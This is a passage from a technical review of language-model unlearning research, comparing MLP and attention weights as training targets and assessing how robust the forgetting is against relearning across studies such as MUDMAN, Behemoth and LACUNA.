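The choice between MLPs and attention may be too coarse. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared individual matrices in Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. For each configuration, the researchers searched automatically over hyperparameters and rejected any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. They then retrained the model on the forget data and measured how much of the forgetting survived.

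Training the gate matrix worked best in the two models with gated MLPs, and training the first MLP matrix worked best in Pythia-14M, which has no gate. The up matrix and attention's value and output matrices were also possible targets. Training the query, key or down matrices damaged retained performance so much that the researchers recommend leaving them frozen.

The gate and down matrices have the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the contrast between them. Size also cannot explain why the output matrix did better than the query matrix, which is equally large. The value matrix is a stronger candidate than its results suggest, because in Llama-3.2-1B it has only a sixteenth as many weights as the gate matrix.

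Sondej and colleagues suggest that the gate works best because it can switch neurons off in a way that resists retraining. The gradients show how this could happen. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the outputs of the gate and up matrices for neuron $i$, so that its MLP coefficient is $m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = m_i\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,(v_i\cdot\delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = \mathrm{SiLU}'(g_i)\,u_i\,(v_i\cdot\delta).$$

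When $g_i$ is strongly negative, all three gradients nearly vanish. At $g_i = -10$, both SiLU and its slope are smaller than 0.0005 in size, so retraining has almost no gradient to reactivate the neuron. Setting the value vector $v_i$ to zero doesn't give this protection. The coefficient $m_i$ stays large, which keeps the gradient for $v_i$ large, so retraining can rebuild the vector quickly. Setting $u_i$ to zero also leaves the gradient for $u_i$ intact. The protection from a negative $g_i$ is probably weaker against an attacker who trains with Adam, which enlarges small gradients.

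The best MLP target is the matrix that helps set the coefficients, and the worst is the one that contains the value vectors, which complicates the usual case for training MLPs. If MLPs store facts in their value vectors, successful MLP-only unlearning may often work by blocking access to those facts rather than changing them. That would fit the experiments of Hong and colleagues, in which restoring the original coefficients of the last few MLPs brought back most of the lost output.

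*In-Cell Learning* (2026) studied the opposite task, writing new knowledge into a model, and found a similar order. It measured how many bits the model absorbed for each point lost on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. The figure was 911 for the gate and up matrices together, 705 for attention, 594 for the whole MLP and only 210 for the down matrix. The experiment did not test unlearning, but it suggests that changes to the down matrix are damaging in general.

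In mixture-of-experts models, a small matrix called a router chooses which MLPs, or experts, process each token, so unlearning can also work by changing that choice. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient ascent to only the routers or only the experts of a Qwen model. In both cases, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 41.9% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Changing which MLPs the model used therefore had about the same effect as changing the MLPs themselves, with far fewer trainable weights. Both runs also damaged the model badly, with MMLU accuracy dropping from 59.8% to 29.8% when the routers were trained and 32.4% when the experts were trained. Neither run trained attention alone.

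### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether MLPs are better targets because of their function or their size, researchers would need to give MLP and attention modules the same number of trainable parameters. This is difficult with full weight matrices, since MLPs have two to four times as many weights as attention modules in Llama models, but easy with LoRA, because the ranks can differ. In each block of Llama-3-8B, adapters of rank $r$ have $26{,}624r$ trainable parameters on the four attention matrices and $55{,}296r$ on the three MLP matrices. Rank 27 for attention and rank 13 for the MLPs would give each 718,848 trainable parameters per block.

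The comparison still depends on the unit used. *In-Cell Learning* found that attention absorbed 74% more knowledge than the MLP per constrained weight, but nearly the same amount per unit of budget actually used (117 for attention and 118 for the MLP). The 74% advantage arose because the researchers gave every matrix the same rank, even though attention's matrices are smaller. Someone who only wants the best unlearned model can ignore this and train whatever works, but inferring where facts are stored requires matching the sizes.

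The learning rate needs separate tuning for each set of modules. At a shared learning rate, Adam's first step moves Llama-2-7B's larger MLPs about 1.4 times as far in total as its attention modules. A change of the same size may also affect the output more in one set of modules than in the other. A rate that suits MLPs could be too low for attention, making attention appear unable to forget, or high enough to badly damage the model.

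Finally, researchers should compare forgetting at equal retention, because almost any set of modules can forget more if it is allowed to do more damage. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tuned two standard methods on Llama-3.1-8B while allowing the loss on ordinary text to rise by at most 0.1%. Neither method reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. In other runs, fine-tuning on related facts could usually reverse the forgetting that came after a model had passed a similar limit. If one set of modules seems to forget more because it did more damage, the extra forgetting may therefore be easy to undo.

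A comparison also has to use the same measure of retention throughout. The two single-module runs on OLMo-7B were almost equal on MMLU but 12 points apart on retain-set knowledge, so whether they count as matched depends on the measure.

| Study | Equal trainable parameters | Learning rate tuned for each set of modules | Forgetting compared at equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Huang | No, the MLPs had twice as many | None reported | No, although MMLU was close |
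| Cha and colleagues | No, the MLPs had 1.25 to 2.5 times as many | No, one fixed rate | No, they set a target for forgetting instead |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, if the ranks were equal | None described | None described |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | No | Not needed for pruning | No, they compared the largest gaps |
| Sondej and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Nearly, with a shared limit on retain loss |

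The 2025 study by Sondej and colleagues comes closest, meeting one requirement and nearly meeting another, but its largest model has about one billion parameters. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) applied a similar protocol to models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. They tuned each method over 30 trials and stopped every run at the same limit on how far the model's predictions for ordinary text could drift from the original model's. They then measured how much forgetting survived an attempt to retrain the model.

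However, they used this protocol to compare unlearning methods, not modules. Their own method changes only MLPs, for simplicity and because they take MLPs to be the main store of facts, and they leave attention's key and value matrices to future work. Sondej and Yang had given much the same reasons a year earlier. The good results of both methods show that training only MLPs can work well, but without an attention-only run, they cannot confirm that MLPs are the main store of facts.

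## Choosing MLPs by their role in fact recall

In 2024, Guo and colleagues trained only the MLPs that look up facts and compared the result with training other sets of weights. The forgetting carried over best to a new question format when they trained the lookup MLPs, and less well when they trained all the MLPs. Most of their experiments tested editing, but two tasks tested unlearning.

### Finding the fact-lookup MLPs

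For sports facts, the researchers used 1,567 athletes from the dataset used in Google DeepMind's study of Pythia. They trained a *probe*, here a logistic regression, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. If the MLPs in certain layers look up the sport, the probe should become much more accurate across those layers. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup MLPs. In Gemma-7B, these are 6 of the 28 MLPs.

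Probes would not work for CounterFact, whose answers do not fall into a few categories. There the team used *path patching*, which corrupts the signal along one connection between two modules and measures the effect on the output. It took two rounds:

1. They corrupted the direct connection from each attention head and MLP to the output, and measured the change in the logit gap between the correct answer and an incorrect one. The modules with large effects made up the extraction mechanism.
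2. They corrupted the connections from each MLP to the extraction mechanism. An MLP counted as a lookup MLP if this changed the gap by more than 0.02.

In Gemma-2-9B, the search picked out 11 of 42 MLPs, in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

Guo and colleagues contrast this with *output tracing*, which scores a module by its effect on the answer, whatever route the effect takes. Causal tracing is one example. Another is *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to swapping activations between two runs. If a module's output is $a$ on the normal prompt and $\tilde a$ on a corrupted one, the estimated change in the measured output $L$ is

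$$\Delta L \approx (\tilde a - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Output tracing can give a high score to a late MLP that raises the logit for "football", even if that MLP doesn't retrieve the fact. Path patching also measures the final logits, but its second round counts only the part of an MLP's effect that passes through the extraction mechanism. On the sports facts in Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods favoured late MLPs, but in Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing found some of the lookup MLPs.

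### Unlearning basketball

The main unlearning experiment trained Gemma-7B to forget which athletes play basketball while retaining who plays baseball and American football. The loss combined a forgetting term with ordinary training losses on the other athletes and on general text. The researchers trained on 80% of the athletes and tested on the rest.

Each model was tested in the format used for training, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and with a multiple-choice question offering football, baseball, basketball and golf. The sets of weights selected by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random were each the same size as the set in the lookup MLPs. Lower values are better in the two basketball columns.

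| Weights trained | Basketball, trained format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| All weights | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Random modules | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |

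The first four rows are practically identical in the trained format but differ on the multiple-choice question. When attribution patching was used to choose the weights, the model never gave the right answer in the trained format, but it still picked basketball 77% of the time when it saw the options.

Freezing attention does not explain the advantage of training only the lookup MLPs. Attention was also frozen when all MLPs were trained, and that model did worse on multiple choice than the model with all weights trainable. The all-MLP run included the six lookup MLPs, so also training the other 22 seems to have made the forgetting less robust.

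The loss suggests a reason. The forgetting term is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. If $z$ is that sport's logit, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p.$$

The gradients for the other logits are also proportional to $p$. Suppose a few late modules learn to block "basketball" in the trained format and push $p$ down to 0.01. The forgetting gradient to every weight then falls to about 1% of its maximum, which tends to limit further change in the lookup MLPs, although Adam partly compensates for small gradients. Training only the lookup MLPs rules out this shortcut. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation without the gradient argument. Their mask counts are consistent with it, since an unrestricted mask drew disproportionately on the extraction heads.

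### How far the basketball result generalizes

A model that had simply forgotten the athletes' sports would guess among the four options and score 0.25. This model scored 0.110, so it was avoiding the answer "basketball". That answer is correct for all the forgotten athletes and none of the others, so a model could pass by never choosing it. The near-zero scores on athletes outside the training data also suggest that the models learned something about the sport in general.

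The first version of the paper, from October 2024, has a task without this shortcut, in which Gemma-7B had to unlearn the sports of 16 athletes from all three sports. It also reports three editing tasks. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on the original answers, so lower is again better.

| Task | Lookup MLPs | All MLPs | All weights | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn the sports of 16 athletes | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.391 | 0.910 |
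| Edit 16 athletes to play golf | 0.108 | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.945 |
| Edit all basketball players to play golf | 0.257 | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.866 |
| Edit 16 CounterFact facts (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.295 | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.481 |

Training the lookup MLPs did best on all five tasks. Training all MLPs did better than training everything on three tasks and worse on two. With 16 athletes, though, the gap between 0.175 and 0.281 is a difference of fewer than two people.

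Causal tracing did much better on CounterFact than elsewhere. In that task it happened to select four of the 11 lookup MLPs, while attribution patching selected one and scored 0.944. This suggests, but does not show, that changing the lookup MLPs makes the difference.

The comparison with training all weights may be unfair because these runs all used the same learning rate, 0.00001. When the team later tried several rates on editing tasks, the best one depended heavily on which weights they trained. In one sweep, which edited 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B, training all weights at 0.00001 preserved 89.2% of the other facts. Halving the rate preserved 98.8%, about as many as training the lookup MLPs. The rate was probably also too high in the unlearning task with 16 athletes, where the all-weights model kept only 57% of its accuracy on other athletes.

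In the December 2024 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rates, and the lookup MLPs kept their lead on editing. Averaged over all three models, editing individual athletes through the lookup MLPs produced the new answer on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than the main alternatives did. When they edited a whole sport at once, most choices of which weights to edit did about equally well. They did not rerun the experiments in the basketball unlearning table with tuned rates.

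The number of weights probably doesn't explain the result. The team also unlearned basketball facts by switching off weights with masks of various sizes. Every kind of mask could remove the answer in the trained format, but the forgetting carried over to multiple choice only when the masks were limited to the lookup MLPs.

### Relearning and probing

A new question format is a mild test, so the researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by retraining. They edited the models to assign 16 or 64 athletes one of the two wrong sports, then retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining used a rank-512 LoRA on all linear modules for 20 steps.

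Relearning brought back up to 63% of the answers when causal tracing had chosen the weights, and about 20% when the team had edited the lookup MLPs. Guessing among three sports would give 33%. But training all weights, all MLPs, random modules or random MLPs also gave what the paper calls competitive results. If even a random choice resists relearning nearly as well, the test is stronger evidence against output tracing than for fact lookup.

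The only comparable relearning test after actual unlearning comes from the first version of the paper. The team took the models that had unlearned 16 athletes and retrained them for ten steps on two of those athletes. Accuracy on all 16 stayed near 33% if unlearning had trained the lookup MLPs or all weights. The other models answered almost perfectly, including the one with all MLPs trained, so here too freezing attention did not in itself protect against relearning.

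Relearning was uninformative on the other tasks. A model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can reasonably guess the rest, and every model recovered completely after edits that covered a whole sport. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so relearning was too weak an attack to reveal differences between them.

Probes give a more direct view of what the models still encode. After editing some athletes' sports, the team trained probes to read the sport of athletes whose facts should not have changed, then applied these probes to the edited athletes. When the edits targeted weights chosen by output tracing, the probes' accuracy at finding the original sport peaked at nearly 100% in early layers. The probes found the original sport least often after edits to the lookup MLPs, and they also detected the new sport earlier and more consistently after those edits. In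 Gemma-2-9B, training all weights, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as training the lookup MLPs.

This result follows partly from the design. An edit that changes only late modules leaves the early layers' computation unchanged, so any probe that worked on those layers will still work. The result still fits the storage-and-transfer account's prediction that changes to extraction leave a fact encoded. It is weaker evidence that training the lookup MLPs erases anything, because an edit writes a competing answer into the same place. If a probe outputs "baseball" where it used to output "football", the edit has overwritten the fact, whereas plain unlearning supplies no replacement answer.

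### Attention heads left out of the lookup

The researchers used a good deal of judgment to identify the lookup MLPs. For the sports facts, they chose layers from the shape of a probe's accuracy curve, and for CounterFact they set the cut-off of 0.02. The probe reads the residual stream, to which both attention and MLPs contribute, so a rise in accuracy across a layer does not show which of the two looked up the sport.

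Guo and colleagues checked attention in Gemma-7B and found that averaging out all the heads after layer 7 had little effect on how the model represented the sport. Unlike the DeepMind team, they found heads after layer 2 that did affect this representation and might take part in the lookup. They left these heads out because the heads could also do other things, such as joining the parts of a name, and because earlier studies had attributed most of the lookup to MLPs.

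The experiments therefore assume part of the storage-and-transfer account. They include no run that trained these heads, alone or with the lookup MLPs, and no run that trained only attention. The results favour some MLPs over others but do not show that early attention would have been a worse choice.

The facts are also simple, with a single subject and a short answer, and the probes rely on there being only three sports. Hazardous knowledge about biology lacks this structure. Even for simple facts, researchers have to repeat the search for each kind of fact and each model, since the lookup layers for sports and CounterFact differ.

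### Components that change role during training

The lookup MLPs are the ones that look up facts before training starts, and training might change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that a choice made in advance can freeze components the model is about to need. They followed the circuits for various tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in the ordinary way. If $I_\theta(i\to j)$ is the effect on the output of intervening on the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the distance between the circuits before and after training is

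$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i,j}\big|I_{\theta}(i\to j) - I_{\theta'}(i\to j)\big|,$$

which they then normalize to make tasks comparable. Attention circuits generally moved further than MLP circuits. On a set of factual questions called zsRE, the distances in Mistral-7B were 1.20 for attention and 0.41 for MLPs, in units of 0.00001. Some of this difference may come from counting, because every attention head contributes its own matrices to the sum and an MLP contributes only two.

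They then trained either 800 components of Mistral-7B from the original circuit or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLPs. In ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, both selections beat training all components, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random selection. Choosing components from the circuit of a fully fine-tuned copy worked better, which supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date.

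On unlearning, the objection is milder. The team made a model unlearn hazardous biology while preserving its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions:

| Components trained | Wrong answers on hazardous biology | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |

The original circuit beat the random selection by about two points on each measure. Chen and colleagues call such success an "illusion of effectiveness" because they think it depends on MLP circuits happening to change little during training. But if MLPs largely keep their roles, that helps fact unlearning, because the lookup MLPs found before training should still be the right targets afterwards. Extraction heads chosen in advance would be riskier targets.

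The experiment also differs quite a bit from the one by Guo and colleagues. Mistral-7B has 32 blocks, so at most 64 of the 800 components in the arithmetic runs can have been MLP matrices.

*CLUE* (2025), an earlier paper by four of the six authors, introduced a circuit-based unlearning method and reported a clearer benefit from localization. Several localized methods preserved more of a model's other abilities than gradient ascent and NPO without localization. However, some of the localized methods also update the weights differently, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole gain.

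Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether it helps to change which weights are being trained partway through unlearning. Using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on a variant of TOFU, they trained about six million weights in the MLPs' down matrices, selecting whole value vectors. At step 160 of 200, their method could replace up to 10% of the selection. This raised a score of forgetting minus damage by an average of 0.002 with NPO and 0.005 with a simpler variant of NPO. The best possible replacement at that step would have raised it by only 0.006 and 0.013.

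These small gains might mean that the important value vectors had not changed much. But the replacements came from a ranking made before training, and they had only 40 steps left to help.

### Whether the location of a fact predicts where to train

A more basic objection is that the place where a model stores a fact may not be the best place to remove it, as Hase and colleagues found for editing. Testing this requires knowing where the fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one attribution method to check another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree.

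Qian and colleagues added invented facts to Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, so they knew where each fact was stored. Their localization score had a 98% chance of ranking a true location above a false one. They then unlearned each of 36 facts with NPO, once through a LoRA and once through the model's own weights. Training the location where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36.

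The LoRA won for 35 of the 36 facts, so the results were not random. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the study's use of 18 pairs suggests, a result this one-sided would produce agreement of about half. The experiment shows that how weights can change may matter more than where the fact is stored. It does not compare early MLPs with late ones, or MLPs with attention.

Their comparison on the TOFU variant is more relevant to the choice between MLPs. They tried ten other ways of selecting the six million weights, including random selection, which outperformed seven of the other nine with both losses. Random selection beat one causal method by 0.11 with NPO and 0.12 with the other loss. They credit that method partly to Guo and colleagues, but it selected individual value vectors instead of whole lookup MLPs.

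Careful selection within the MLPs may therefore do little to improve the usual balance between forgetting and damage. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, since four of the six choices in their basketball experiment looked equally good until the question format changed. Qian and colleagues leave testing the forgetting against stronger attacks to future work.

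## Tests in models where the stored facts are controlled

In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared three published methods for choosing which value vectors to train during unlearning. Choosing the same number of vectors at random worked better than all three methods in both models they tested. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, gives two possible explanations. The methods may have failed to find the vectors that store the facts, or finding those vectors may not help unlearning.

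Telling these explanations apart requires knowing where the facts are stored, so some researchers, including Qian and colleagues, plant facts in weights they choose. Others train a model only on facts they invented. This makes damage easier to measure because they can test the model on everything it learned, whereas MMLU samples only a tiny part of what a pretrained model has learned.

### A small model that knows only invented facts

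In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-block, 31-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch. Its training text described 120,000 invented subjects with six relations each, and every relation had 400 possible answers. Subjects, relations and answers were all number codes, and the three groups had no tokens in common. A typical sentence gave subject 125, relation 3 and answer 48, with filler between them. After 460 passes through the data, the model answered 95.4% of the questions correctly.

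The researchers then changed some of these facts by fine-tuning. They tried every subset of the six blocks, and within each subset they trained only the MLPs, only the attention modules, or both. There were four tasks:

- change the answer for one fact
- change ten facts that shared an answer to another shared answer
- change ten facts with different answers to ten new answers
- "forget" a whole relation, by teaching the model to give the same answer for every subject.

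The first three tasks are editing tasks. The fourth is closer to unlearning, but it still trains the model towards a new answer instead of away from an old one, and a model could pass it while still encoding all the old answers.

Full fine-tuning of a single block's MLP or attention module was enough to make one or ten changes, and the model stayed accurate on other facts. The choice of block mattered more with ten changes. Training the MLP of the first or last block, or the attention module of the last block, did the least damage.

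With LoRA, editing only attention tended to preserve more of the other facts than editing only the MLPs or editing both, even when the edits were equally successful. This favours attention, although its adapters are also smaller, which may limit the damage they do.

Forgetting a whole relation was much harder. Training on 5% of the relation's facts generally changed nearly all the others, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell to between 70% and 80%. With LoRA, the best trade-offs came from training all modules or only the MLPs.

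The damage surprised Iofinova and Alistarh. The model could have left its stored facts unchanged and learned to give one fixed answer whenever a question mentioned that relation. Attention seems well suited to learning such a shortcut under the storage-and-transfer account, since it brings both the relation and the answer to the last token. The weaker results for attention-only training are therefore mild evidence against the account, unless the MLPs' larger size explains them.

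They also traced the model's recall, much as Meng and colleagues had in GPT-2. Among the attention modules, only the first moved the prediction back towards the right answer when its output was restored. Yet the last attention module was the best one to fine-tune for ten edits. As in the cases Hase and colleagues found, tracing was a poor guide to where training works.

### A relation that survives through its twin

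In a second model, with 170,000 subjects, the first two relations had two possible answers each. The answers always matched, so knowing one was enough to infer the other.

To make this model forget the first relation through full fine-tuning, the researchers had to train both MLPs and attention modules, but they did not need to train every block. Even when they fine-tuned all the weights, the model gave the new answer for the first relation but kept nearly all its old answers for the second. With lower-rank LoRA updates, more of the forgetting carried over to the second relation, and the result also depended on which layers they trained.

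So the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answer when asked about the other relation. Training both kinds of module gave the best results on the fact being trained, but it can still leave the information elsewhere in the model. This does not prove that the first relation's own encoding survived, because the model may have stored the two relations separately.

A third model contained chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing where Mary worked had almost no effect on the model's answer about where she lived.

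### Why a few facts can go into either module

A theoretical result offers one explanation for why either module was enough for small edits. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied how many associations a single matrix can store. Suppose each input $x$ has a random unit vector $e_x$, and its answer $f(x)$ has a random unit vector $u_{f(x)}$. With vectors written as rows, a matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

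$$W = \sum_x e_x^{\top} u_{f(x)}, \qquad e_xW = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x'\neq x}(e_x\cdot e_{x'})\,u_{f(x')}.$$

The first term on the right is the correct answer, and the rest is interference from the other facts. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each interfering term is small. Nichani and colleagues proved that a $d \times d$ matrix can store roughly $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, if each input has its own answer.

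The matrix in this construction can be in an MLP or be one of attention's value matrices, which can store facts in the same way. A proof for an invented recall task shows that a one-block transformer can answer every question if either its attention or its MLP has enough weights for the number of facts and its dimensions meet some conditions.

The six blocks of Pythia-31M have about 1.6 million attention weights and 3.1 million MLP weights. Ten new answers would need only a tiny fraction of either, but replacing 120,000 answers is a much larger change. This may partly explain why MLPs did better only on the larger task.

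But training may not find the weights that a theorem shows to exist. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), attention-only models failed to learn even an artificial dataset of three-token sentences. Their loss stopped at 5.59, while the best possible value was 0.80. Models with an MLP reached 0.81, including one whose attention was fixed to treat all tokens equally. The paper concludes that transformers need an MLP to acquire knowledge in pretraining and attributes the advantage to the MLP's large number of weights. Both papers therefore treat size as important, so they disagree less than they seem to.

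Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, went further and built the storage-and-transfer account into small transformers. They inserted MLPs that stored a known set of facts, and attention only had to pick out the right key and pass it on. They could then edit facts almost perfectly by swapping in an MLP that stored the new set. When 10% of the facts had to change, the scores of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30%. This editing result comes from models designed to keep all their facts in one replaceable part, and pretrained models are unlikely to be organized that way.

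### Unlearning in the right and wrong value vectors

To find out whether a perfect search would help, Lee and colleagues decided in advance which value vectors would store the forget set. They used TOFU's invented authors and two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set. The resulting model had never seen the forget set, so it could serve as the ideal result of unlearning.
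2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the forget set into those vectors only.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

The comparison handles the trade-off between forgetting and damage better than most. The researchers blended each unlearned model's weights with those of the model before unlearning, in steps of 5%, producing a series of models that had forgotten progressively more. They scored each one on *extraction strength*, which is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. They also recorded the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality when model utility had dropped to 95% of its starting value.

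These are the results for NPO, averaged over five runs. Higher is better on both measures, so −8 is better than −9.

| Model and measure | Vectors that stored the facts | Other vectors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, area under the curve | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| Llama, log forget quality | −8.56 | −9.45 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, area under the curve | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| OLMo, log forget quality | −14.33 | −14.19 | 0.72 |

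The other three methods were a weighted form of gradient ascent, DPO with "I don't know" answers, and a method that scrambles internal vectors. None showed a significant difference, and all 16 p-values were above 0.3. The vectors that stored the facts had the better average in nine of the 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. A smaller test with NPO on invented personal records also found no significant difference ($p = 0.44$).

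A p-value above 0.3 does not show that two choices are equally good, especially with five runs. For NPO on Llama, treating the runs as independent gives a rough 95% range for the benefit of choosing the right vectors, from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.01 in the area under the curve. For comparison, the worst of the three published methods had scored 0.038 below random selection on this model. A large benefit on this measure is therefore unlikely. The experiment is much less informative about log forget quality, where the same calculation gives a range from −1.6 to +3.4.

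The experiment also leaves out attention. Lee and colleagues followed earlier work in treating MLPs as the main store of knowledge, and they list the omission among their limitations. The experiment does not compare early MLPs with late ones either. Both sets of value vectors were drawn at random from the whole model, so each contained about a tenth of the vectors in every layer. The result is therefore compatible with the advantage that Guo and colleagues found for training whole fact-lookup MLPs.

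### How the wrong vectors can undo a fact

Losses computed from the model's outputs might have failed to use the advantage of the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target on Llama. They trained the chosen vectors to make each layer's MLP output match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong vectors matched these outputs about as well as training the right ones.

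The sum of value vectors shows how this is possible. Let $T$ be the vectors that learned the forget set, $\Delta_i$ the change that learning made to vector $i$, and $R$ the other set. If the MLP coefficients stay fixed, training $R$ can restore the old output by finding changes $\delta_j$ such that, for every token $t$ in the forget set,

$$\sum_{j\in R} m_j(t)\,\delta_j = -\sum_{i\in T} m_i(t)\,\Delta_i.$$

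These equations are linear, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,434 vectors in $R$ to solve them with. An exact solution normally exists for up to that many tokens. The forget set has more tokens, but similar questions produce similar coefficients, so an approximate solution may work well.

In this solution, though, the forget set's facts are still in $T$, whose vectors the researchers had frozen. The vectors in $R$ write the opposite into the residual stream, which cancels the output of $T$ on the forget set's questions. A prompt that activates $T$ more strongly than $R$ might bring a fact back, and so might a little retraining. Training the wrong vectors might therefore only suppress the facts, even if training the right ones would erase them. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts could be recovered in either case.

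### Personal data planted in known weights

*LACUNA*, a testbed presented at the COLM conference in 2026, restricts which weights can learn particular facts. Researchers continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, drawn from attention and MLPs in all but the last two blocks. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

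After unlearning, the researchers scored every weight by how much it had changed, and in some versions by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned. *Localization precision* is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than one from outside them. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each method, the researchers used the version of the score that gave the highest precision.

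The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses in the smaller model. The first two result columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU, points | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
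| Gradient difference in the known weights | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits MLP down matrices. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO. All three scored at or barely above chance on precision, for every kind of personal data and in both models. Some still scored very well on forgetting. When MemFlex targeted driver's license numbers in the smaller model, the share of correct tokens fell to zero on the forget set and stayed at 96.9% on the retain set, but its precision was 0.500.

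This low precision is weaker evidence against SimNPO than it seems. If the researchers trained with Adam, as is usual, the size of a weight's change may be a poor indicator of whether the method targeted that weight.

To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on other personal data, then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times. When the data were email addresses, models unlearned with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large part of the forget set. SimNPO models leaked less, and models unlearned by applying gradient difference to the weights known to store the facts leaked least. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as gradient difference did.

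The researchers take this as evidence that precise unlearning is closer to erasure. That may be true, but the comparison lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. The methods differ not only in precision but also in their losses and in how many weights they change. A fairer test would rerun gradient difference on an equally large set of wrong weights and check whether more people's data leaked.

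### What the testbed shows about modules

*LACUNA* does not report separate results for attention and MLPs. It chose individual weights at random, so each kind of module received personal data roughly in proportion to its size. The models learned the data even though a sizeable part of it went into attention.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only certain modules, but they were not more precise inside those modules. In preliminary tests, the researchers also stored each group's data in complete attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorized about as much. But every group had a mixture of heads and neurons, so these tests do not show whether heads alone could have stored the data.

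Qian and colleagues later used the 7-billion-parameter model to compare ways of selecting value vectors. They trained only the MLP down matrices, even though the personal data was also in attention and the other MLP matrices. Random selection had done well on their variant of TOFU, but here it ranked ninth of ten methods with NPO and last with SimNPO. With NPO, its average score for forgetting minus damage was 5.1, compared with 6.5 for the best method. With SimNPO, the scores were 1.0 and 1.7.

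Careful selection can therefore help, but the best choice depended heavily on the loss. The causal method that ranked first with NPO ranked eighth with SimNPO. The data was stored in the same place both times, so the ranking should not have changed so much if the methods were succeeding by finding that place.

### From planted facts to pretrained ones

Of these experiments, *Behemoth* most closely resembles how a pretrained model acquires facts, because training determined where they were stored. But the model is tiny, its language is a list of codes, and the number of subjects was chosen to nearly fill its capacity. A large model with more spare capacity might forget a relation with much less damage.

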